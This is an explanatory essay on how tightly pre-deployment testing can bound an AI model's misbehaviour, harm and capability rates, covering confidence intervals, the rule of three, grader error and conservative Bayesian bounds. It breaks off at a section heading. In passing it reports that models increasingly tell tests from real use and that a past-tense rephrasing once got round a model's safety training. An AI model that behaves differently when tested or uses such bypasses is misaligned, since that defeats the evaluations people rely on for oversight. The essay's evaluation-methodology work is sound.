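# How tightly pre-deployment testing can bound the risk of an AI model

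## What is being measured and what makes an interval honest

Companies that build AI models test them before release to find out what they can do and how often they go wrong. They use the results of this pre-deployment testing to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Every result has a margin of error, even if it isn't reported. Running more tests reduces part of that margin, but the rest remains because the tests differ from the conditions in which the model will be used.

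Testing takes several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers search for inputs that make the model fail, and change tactics as they learn. In a capability test, evaluators try hard to get the model to do one particular dangerous thing, such as writing a working cyberattack, and see how far it gets. In a small trial release, a limited group, often the company's own staff, uses the model for real work before the wider release. The US developer Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a *System Card* (2026) that covers all four. To look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, the company generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, had experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and monitored pilot use.

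The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on pre-deployment tests. In 2025 several developers shipped new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, even though it had not shown that they would.

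### Misbehaviour, harm and capability

Discussions of test results often confuse three quantities. The misbehaviour rate is the share of interactions in which the model gives a specified bad output, whether or not harm follows. The harm rate is the share of interactions in real use that lead to a specified harm, and it must be stated per conversation, per task or per year. Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it.

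Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the responses that did not help. On the company's consumer site, 99.53% of responses were harmless, give or take 0.08 points, so the misbehaviour rate was about 0.5% per prompt. Through the interface that software developers use, without the site's standing safety instructions, 94.67% were harmless, give or take 0.73 points. The underlying model was the same both times, so each rate, though measured to within one percentage point, applies only to the model in that setting.

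Neither figure is a harm rate. Every prompt in the set was a harmful request, while most requests from ordinary users are not. Anthropic also graded strictly on purpose, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use and failed only because they included procedural detail. Even a clearly bad answer causes harm only if someone acts on it. The figures can also understate harm, because a response that passes every item on the grading list may still hurt the person who follows it.

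The same document gives the model's misbehaviour rate to within a point but is far less precise about its capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The biology experts' median was 2. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the threshold and applied the protections it would need if it did.

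Systems with the same capability can also cause harm at different rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two versions have the same underlying capability, but their harm rates may differ because different people use them for different things and the safeguards stop different requests.

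### Coverage

A confidence interval is a range that a statistical procedure computes from data. The procedure's coverage is how often its ranges would contain the true value if testers repeated the whole exercise many times. A 95% confidence interval is supposed to have coverage of at least 95%.

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, but its actual coverage can be much lower. The usual textbook interval for a rate takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts about two standard errors. If testers run 1,000 conversations and see no failures, the formula gives a range from zero to zero. If the true misbehaviour rate is one in 1,000, a test of this size will show no failures about 37% of the time, and each time the interval will exclude the true rate. Its coverage is therefore at most 63%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the test will show no failures about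 90% of the time, and coverage drops below 10%. The same formula works well for failures that happen in a third of conversations, but it breaks down for the rare failures testers may be looking for.

A credible interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the analyst's beliefs about the possible values before the test. The analyst updates the prior on the data by Bayes' rule, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. This is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, which is how likely the rate is to lie in the range. But that probability is only as reliable as the prior, and if the prior is wrong, there is no guarantee of how often such ranges contain the true rate.

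### What "honest" means

Statisticians use "honest" in a technical sense that goes back to Li (1989), in *Honest Confidence Regions for Nonparametric Regression*. An honest interval contains the true value at the stated frequency in every situation that the stated assumptions allow, including the unlikely ones. In symbols, let F be the set of situations the assumptions allow, θ(f) the true value in situation f, and C the interval. Then C is honest at level 1 − α if

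the smallest value of P(θ(f) lies in C), over all f in F, is at least 1 − α.

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and the top end of an honest interval is an upper bound. "Honest" describes the interval's coverage, not the tester's sincerity, so a scrupulous tester who applies the textbook formula to a rare failure still publishes a dishonest interval. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) gives the practical reason for requiring honesty. With an honest procedure, the sample size at which coverage comes close to its promised level does not depend on which situation is true. Without that guarantee, nobody can tell whether a given sample is large enough, because the answer depends on what the test is meant to find out.

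Honesty costs width, and Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, worked out how much. Take the situation that actually holds, and a second one, also within the assumptions, in which the quantity of interest is very different but the test data would look nearly the same. Now move in small steps from one to the other. At every step the interval must cover the value that would be true there, with probability 1 − α. Since the data hardly change along the way, the interval must cover each of those values almost as often in the actual situation too. Adding them up gives a minimum for the average length of the interval:

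average length ≥ (1 − α − ε/4) × gap.

The gap is how much the quantity differs between the two situations, and ε measures how different the data would look, from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). When ε is 0, a 95% interval must on average be at least 95% as long as the gap.

This minimum applies even if the model never misbehaves. An honest interval for its misbehaviour rate will still be wide if the assumptions allow for a bad model that would have produced the same test results. Low studied the height of an unknown curve at a point. If the analyst allows that the curve might be rough, the interval has to be long enough for a rough curve, even if the real one is perfectly smooth. One exception is when the analyst can also assume that the curve only rises or only falls. Intervals can then be shorter in the easy cases and stay honest, so the kind of assumption matters as well as its strength.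 In general, though, cleverer statistics will not avoid the extra width. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026), which studies one widely used construction, finds that every honest test in its setting loses power in the same pattern.

Without assumptions, an interval with guaranteed coverage can be too wide to be useful. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) starts from an older proof by Bahadur and Savage that no bounded interval for an average can guarantee its coverage for every possible distribution, because an enormous value can be too rare to turn up in the sample and still dominate the average. A harm rate avoids this problem because it lies between 0 and 1, but the average loss, in money or lives, is subject to it unless someone assumes a limit on how large a loss can be. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under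 Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) applies Low's result to studies in which some kinds of people all received the same treatment, so the data contain no comparison for them. Unless the analyst restricts the possibilities, any interval with guaranteed coverage then has unlimited worst-case average length.

An interval is honest only relative to its assumptions, which is its weakness. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* argues that in curve estimation, analysts hold the relevant assumptions loosely and can hardly check them, which leaves the widths "essentially arbitrary". This criticism is fair, and it is a reason to print the assumptions next to the interval, so that a reader who rejects one of them can see that they must reject the interval too.

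### When more data do not help

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data, combined with assumptions, would narrow it only to a set smaller than the logical range but larger than a single point. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with the formal distinction behind this concept. In 1949 Koopmans proposed imagining that we know the exact probability distribution of everything observable. Any uncertainty that remained would not be due to sample size. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the same exercise as listing the possible states of the world and eliminating those that accepted theory or unlimited data would contradict.

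Missing answers in a survey are the simplest case. Say 20% of people never reply, and 30% of those who do reply answer yes. That makes 24% of everyone. The silent fifth might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share lies between 24% and 44%. The width is exactly the share of people who did not reply. In general, with p the rate among observed cases and u the unobserved share,

(1 − u)p ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − u)p + u.

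A survey a hundred times as large, with the same response rate, leaves the width at 20 points.

Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, the answer is exactly 30%, but Manski considers that assumption rarely credible outside ideal experiments. A weaker assumption can narrow the interval without reducing it to a single number. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put patients' chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If all three treat patients with the same underlying chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowing comes entirely from that assumption. Under what Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

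Critics have long objected that such ranges are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954 but had backed away from it by 1977 for that reason. Manski answers that a wide range accurately describes weak evidence, and that reporting a single number only hides the assumption that produced it. For release decisions, Manski seems right to start with a no-assumption range, even if it will seldom settle the matter alone. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) says the purpose is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

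Credible intervals do not avoid the problem. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) shows that when a quantity is partially identified, its posterior distribution stays spread out even with infinite data. The prior determines the shape of that distribution, so if a credible interval is narrow, it is narrow because of the prior.

### The gap between tests and use

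AI testing has a missing-data problem of this sort. The test distribution is the mix of inputs that testers use, and the deployment distribution is the mix that the model receives after release. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-deployment results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. They attribute part of the gap to poor measurement, because a model can reach the right answer on many multiple-choice benchmarks by a shortcut. Other failures appear only in use. Language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a user might phrase a request. In one case, putting a harmful request into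 the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

The same review warns that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, and that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. It adds that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI.

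### The best case, and an example

Some of this is ordinary error that better work would remove. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests models for Anthropic, found that runs it had labelled "without thinking", meaning without written reasoning before the answer, had used thinking because a default setting had changed. It corrected them. To see what testing can achieve in principle, we can set such errors aside and assume competent testers, no fraud, and a large but finite budget. Even in this best case, testers don't know in advance what users will do, and the model may behave differently in a test than outside it.

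Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, similarly distinguish what evaluators could do with enough effort from what they cannot do with present methods, however much effort they make. They place setting an upper bound on a model's capability in the second group, because others may get more out of a model than its testers did. They also note that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from the set.

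An honest interval has to allow for both components of total uncertainty, which are sampling error and the unidentified part. Sampling error shrinks as testers run more tests of the same kind. The unidentified part remains however many they run, because those tests do not cover the conditions in question.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations, and the grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as misbehaviour, finds no failures. The developer expects the model to handle one billion conversations after release, 10,000 times as many as in the test. A test of this size would miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations about nine times in ten, and that failure would then happen about a thousand times after release. Finding no failures puts an upper bound on the misbehaviour rate for conversations like those in the test. The bound is above zero,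 and more conversations without a failure would lower it.

Now suppose 1% of the billion conversations are of kinds that the test distribution left out. Even if the testers knew that the model never misbehaves in the other 99%, the overall misbehaviour rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, or up to ten million conversations. The developer could lower that upper bound only by testing the missing kinds of conversation or defending an assumption about how the model behaves in them.

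## What a clean test record shows about rare harms

Take the 100,000 clean test conversations from the example. Suppose, for now, that they are a random sample of what users will send, that each conversation is independent of the others, and that the grader never makes a mistake. If the model misbehaves at a rate p per conversation, one conversation passes with probability 1 − p, and all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

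(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 100,000.

Over a billion conversations, that rate comes to 30,000 failures. The real number could be zero, but a model that will fail 30,000 times after release still has a one in 20 chance of passing the test.

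To bring the expected number of failures down to one, the developer needs an upper bound of one in a billion on the failure rate. That requires about three billion clean tests, three times the number of conversations in the release. A model exactly at this bound would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once after release.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because calculating that probability requires a prior. Using one prior meant to represent complete ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) find in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system with a clean record has only a 50%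 chance of running for the same length of time again without failing.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, and the bound depends on it. At 99% confidence the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, the same 100,000 clean conversations would give an upper bound of about 7,000 failures in a billion instead of 30,000.

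### When the tests find a failure

The same reasoning works when testers do see failures. If they see k failures, the upper end of the exact 95% interval, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing k or more is 2.5%. A tester who only wants an upper bound can use 5% instead of 2.5%, as the rule of three does, and gets a slightly lower figure.

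| Failures in 100,000 tests | Upper bound per 100,000 | Two-sided interval per 100,000 | Upper bound for one billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 105,000 |

These intervals are honest in the sense defined earlier if the tests are independent and come from the right distribution, but they are very wide. After one failure, the two-sided interval for the billion conversations runs from about 250 failures to 56,000. The developer knows that the rate is above zero but little about its size. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, that would take almost ten million tests.

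A developer that finds one failure may want to keep testing until the bound is back down to 3 in 100,000, which takes about 158,000 tests in total if no more failures occur. But the model can now pass in two ways, with no failures in the first 100,000 tests or with one failure in 158,000. A model whose true failure rate is 3 in 100,000 would pass 7.6% of the time, so the bound no longer has 95% confidence. Each further extension raises that percentage. The developer therefore has to decide before testing starts when it will stop.

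The developer will probably try to fix the failure, often by training the model further. Strictly speaking, that produces a new model, and the old model's clean tests count towards the new model's risk bound only if someone can show that the fix changed nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time.

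Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A release that handles a billion conversations can trigger faults this rare even though testing missed them.

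### Concluding that a capability is absent

Tests for dangerous capabilities use the same arithmetic, but count the model's successes instead of its failures. If evaluators ask a model to carry out an attack 100 times and it never succeeds, they still can't conclude that its chance of success is zero.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the question in its title as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators first choose a threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would matter for policy. They assume that the model's success rate is at least p₀, and reject this assumption only if it would make so few successes improbable. If the threshold is 1%, a model exactly at the threshold has a 37% chance of failing all 100 of 100 attempts, so 100 failures are weak evidence. The evaluators need 299 attempts without a success, which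 brings that chance just below 5%.

Evaluators also need enough power, which is the chance that the test will show the capability is absent when it is. A plan with 299 trials allows no successes. A model with a success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would succeed at least once about 26% of the time, so the evaluators could not clear it. If they run 473 trials and allow one success, they keep the same protection against clearing a dangerous model, and the chance of failing to clear this safer one drops to 8%.

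Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the policy claims that went with them. The findings may have been correct, but the evaluations included too few trials to show it. This criticism depends on the thresholds implied by the policy claims, so an evaluator who had a higher threshold in mind could dispute it. Stating the threshold in advance would prevent that dispute.

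The same paper proposes a sequential test. After each trial, the evaluators compare how probable the results so far would be if the capability were absent with how probable they would be if it were at the threshold. They stop once the ratio of the two probabilities passes a preset upper or lower limit. When the capability is absent, this test gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

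A sequential test needs fewer trials than a fixed plan that leaves room for a few successes, but it can't beat the rule of three. Any rule that declares a capability absent after n trials without a success will wrongly clear a model whose true success rate equals the threshold p₀ with probability at least (1 − p₀)^n. With a 1% threshold and 95% confidence, no rule can declare the capability absent before 299 clean trials. A sequential test also measures only how often the model succeeds with the prompts and tools that the evaluators used.

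### Many kinds of harm at once

Developers test for many kinds of harm. The harmful requests Anthropic used to test Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, covered 16 policy areas. If a developer calculates a separate 95% upper bound for each of 16 categories from independent tests, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 56%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of categories. For a clean record in one category, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.8 if there are 16 categories and 7.6 if there are 100. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction for capability tests, along with a less strict one by Simes. Simes's correction ranks the results from most to least convincing and applies the full Bonferroni standard only to the first, but it requires assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

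Dividing a fixed number of tests among the categories raises the upper bound much more than the correction does. If the developer splits its 100,000 conversations evenly, each category gets 6,250, and the corrected upper bound for a clean category is about 92 in 100,000.

A developer can skip the correction if it will make a claim only when every category shows no failures. If one category's true rate is above its uncorrected bound, that category has at most a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the developer will make the false claim at most 5% of the time. The correction is necessary when the developer reports categories separately and can point to the clean ones while others show failures.

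### Prompts that resemble each other

So far every conversation has counted as a separate piece of evidence, but large test sets usually contain many similar conversations because writing 100,000 different scenarios is hard. Suppose testers write 1,000 templates and produce 100 variants of each by changing names, wording or details. If the model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the later variants add less information.

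Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. The usual correction for n tests in groups of m is

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second variant fails, given that a first variant of the same template has failed. With ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the 100,000 conversations are worth about 9,200 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 3 to about 33 in 100,000, or roughly 330,000 failures in a billion conversations.

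Suppose, for example, that a few templates are vulnerable, and that the model fails on one in ten variants of each. A hundred variants will almost certainly expose such a template, so a clean record is good evidence that none of the 1,000 tested templates is vulnerable. By the rule of three, at most 0.3% of all the templates that the testers could have written are vulnerable. Only a tenth of a vulnerable template's variants fail, so the misbehaviour rate is at most 3 in 10,000, close to the formula's answer.

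Adding more variants of each template hardly helps. With 1,000 variants per template, the developer would run a million conversations and have the equivalent of 9,900 independent ones. It would do better to keep to 100,000 conversations but use 10,000 templates with ten variants each, which would give it the equivalent of about 53,000.

A clean record can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between results from the same template, because all the results are the same. The testers have to estimate it from failures of earlier models or assume a value. In the worst case, all the variants of a template pass or fail together. The 100,000 conversations then give only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion conversations. A report should therefore give the number of templates as well as the number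 of conversations.

### Mistakes by the grader

Graders make two kinds of mistake. They miss some bad outputs, and they flag some good ones. Let s be the share of bad outputs that the grader catches, f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and q the share of all outputs that it flags. Then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

If the grader flags nothing, only its misses affect the upper bound, which becomes 3/(s × n). A grader that catches half of the bad outputs (s = 0.5) doubles the bound, from 3 to 6 in 100,000. That is a modest loss of precision if the testers know s. But they usually measure s on bad outputs they already have, and the grader may be worse at recognising a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

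In an extreme case, a grading error alone can produce a clean test record. The forum essay *the coin economy seeding towards generality* mentions a 2026 result by Garware and Zisad in which a strict answer-checking program gave a model a score of zero, while a corrected program gave credit for three-quarters of the same outputs. A similar mistake in a test for a dangerous capability would make a capable model look harmless.

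False positives cause a different problem. Suppose an automatic grader flags 100 of the 100,000 conversations, or 0.1%. To estimate its false positive rate, the testers run it on 10,000 conversations that people have confirmed to be good, and it flags ten, also 0.1%. The formula then gives a misbehaviour rate of zero. But ten flags in 10,000 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true rate is 0.05% and the grader catches 90% of bad outputs, the model misbehaves in about 56 of every 100,000 conversations. That is nearly 20 times the bound from a clean record, even before allowing for sampling error in the 100 flags.

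Running more test conversations through this grader would reduce the uncertainty about q but not about f. Roughly, the testers cannot resolve misbehaviour rates smaller than their uncertainty about f divided by s − f. To measure smaller rates, they have to run the grader on more conversations confirmed to be good, or have people review every flag. Reviewing 100 flags is easy, and review is probably the best option when failures are rare. It removes most of the false alarms, but it doesn't catch bad outputs that the grader never flagged, and reviewers add to the misses when they wrongly dismiss a real failure.

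### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable. As with a billion conversations, even a tiny failure rate matters when use is heavy. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

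Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

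They also examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to the failure rate of one program, which had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% of inputs as its programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aviation standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

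The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, their failure rates multiply and the combined rate becomes tiny. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can miss this. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would think the system hundreds of times more reliable than it is. An AI developer could make the same mistake by multiplying a model's failure rate by that of a safety filter.

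Later standards did not remove the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

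More frequent events are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, enough for an exact confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, far below the human figure. But 50 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

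Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. It drove them in cities where it runs a taxi service, so much of the evidence came from use after release. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually update their cars while collecting the miles and may move them to new roads.

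AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run many conversations at once and much faster than users would. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs more than a million years of testing to reach the aviation standard, but one that receives a single input per day needs only 1.3 years. If a short test conversation cost one cent, three billion of them would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. But testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which Butler and Finelli warned often takes longer than producing it. At one minute each, reading three billion conversations would take about 5,700 years of continuous work, so a model would have to do nearly all of the grading.

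## How far prior knowledge can narrow the range

The bounds so far use only test results, but developers usually know more. They have released earlier models, they know how they trained the new one, and they may have built safeguards with designs that engineers can check. If that knowledge makes a high failure rate unlikely before testing starts, 100,000 conversations without a failure might support an upper bound below 30,000 failures per billion.

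### What a clean record is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another after a test are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A model that never fails is certain to pass n tests, while one that fails at rate p passes them all with probability of about e^(−np), so passing all n favours the first hypothesis by a factor of about e^(np).

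If a model passes 100,000 tests without a failure, the odds that it is perfect, rather than one that fails once in 10,000 conversations, rise by a factor of about 22,000. The factor is 2.7 against a model that fails once in 100,000 conversations, and only 1.1 against one that fails once in a million. An analyst who began with even odds between a perfect model and a one-in-a-million model would end up 52.5% confident in the perfect one. Raising those odds by a factor of 20 would take about three million tests without a failure, the same number that the rule of three gives for a one-in-a-million failure rate.

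Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds on a fixed testing budget. Kaur compares a model that misbehaves at rate p with a better one that misbehaves at a fraction r of that rate. A clean record favours the better model by

[(1 − rp) / (1 − p)]^n ≈ e^(np(1 − r)).

Kaur usually sets r to one half, the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. This comparison takes twice as many tests as a comparison with a perfect model. Kaur uses 100,000 independent tests, the number in our example, as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. With that many tests, a clean record cannot double the odds in favor of the better model if the worse model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 conversations, or 14,000 times in a billion. A feasible benchmark can provide useful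 evidence of safety above this failure rate, but below it, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also finds that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this happens when the worse model's failure rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. At a rate of 1%, the worse model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times. Even a single failure therefore favours the better model, by a factor of about 7, compared with about 14 for a clean record.

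Kaur then audited eight public test suites, using only their sizes and a set of assumed failure rates. Seven are large enough that a model failing on 1% of prompts would have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt. A model failing on one prompt in 1,000 would pass every prompt 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100. The audit does not rank the suites by quality, and some of them measure other things, including the largest, which is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

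A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence in fewer trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a red team can get dangerous output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a rate of one in 1,000. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed attempts multiply those odds by only 7.6. To measure the 90% figure, testers need a reference model that they know to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

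The number of tests a regulator needs depends on the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and so wants those odds to be no higher than 1 to 100 after testing. Suppose also that an unsafe model would fail once in 10,000 prompts, and an acceptable model half as often. If the odds start even, the regulator needs about 92,000 tests without a failure. If they start at 1 to 10, about 46,000 are enough.

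### The worst prior that fits a belief

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. A partial belief such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one in 10 million" is easier to defend, but infinitely many priors fit it, and they can lead to very different conclusions. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a method now known as conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The assessor states only the partial belief, and the method uses whichever of the matching priors gives the least favourable conclusion.

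Zhao and colleagues proved that, for an upper bound on a failure rate, the worst prior has only two points. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that it is at most p, a larger number. The probability θ has to lie somewhere between zero and ε. All of it supports the claim, so the worst place for it is ε, where a clean record is least likely. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any part of it at or below p would also support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it just above p, where a model that violates the claim has its best chance of passing. After n clean tests,

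confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 10 million, and wants to claim that it is at most one in a million. A model with a rate of one in 10 million passes 100,000 tests with probability 0.990, and a model with a rate of one in a million passes them with probability 0.905. The formula gives 0.891 / (0.891 + 0.0905), or 90.8%, so the tests raise the developer's confidence by less than one percentage point.

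The same formula gives either the 95% upper bound that 100,000 clean tests support or the number of clean tests needed to support a given claim.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | 95% upper bound after 100,000 clean tests, in failures per billion | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,500 | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 29,500 | 3.3 million |
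| 80% | 15,700 | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 7,600 | 830,000 |
| 95% | 100 | none |

With 90% prior confidence, the bound is about a quarter of the 30,000 that the rule of three gives. With 50% confidence it is close to 30,000, and with 10% it is higher. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car is as safe as human drivers, an assessor who was already 90% confident that it was 100 times safer would need 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. The RAND calculation gives 275 million. Zhao and colleagues also found that no amount of testing can lower the bound below ε, which is 100 failures in a billion in the table, because the stated belief doesn't support any lower rate.

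These bounds have 95% coverage across a population of models, but not for every model in it. If 90% of models like this one have a failure rate of at most one in 10 million, then at least 95% of those that pass the tests will be within the bound. A model that fails in two of every 100,000 conversations would still pass all the tests 13.5% of the time, and the bound of 7,600 would then be too low.

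Clean tests tighten the bound on the average failure rate more. Before testing, the average could be as high as 10%, because the developer's 10% doubt could be about a model that always fails. After 100,000 clean tests, the worst-case average is about 490 failures in a billion, because the tests would almost certainly have caught a model that fails often. Even with this low average, there is nearly a 4% chance of about 10,000 failures in a billion. Zhao and colleagues warn that each question has its own worst prior, and that using the worst prior for the average to calculate an upper bound gives overly optimistic results.

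An assessor who can defend more detailed prior beliefs gets less pessimistic results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies the prior in more detail. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to language models, but excludes agents and long-context work, where one task depends on another.

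### Using the record of earlier models

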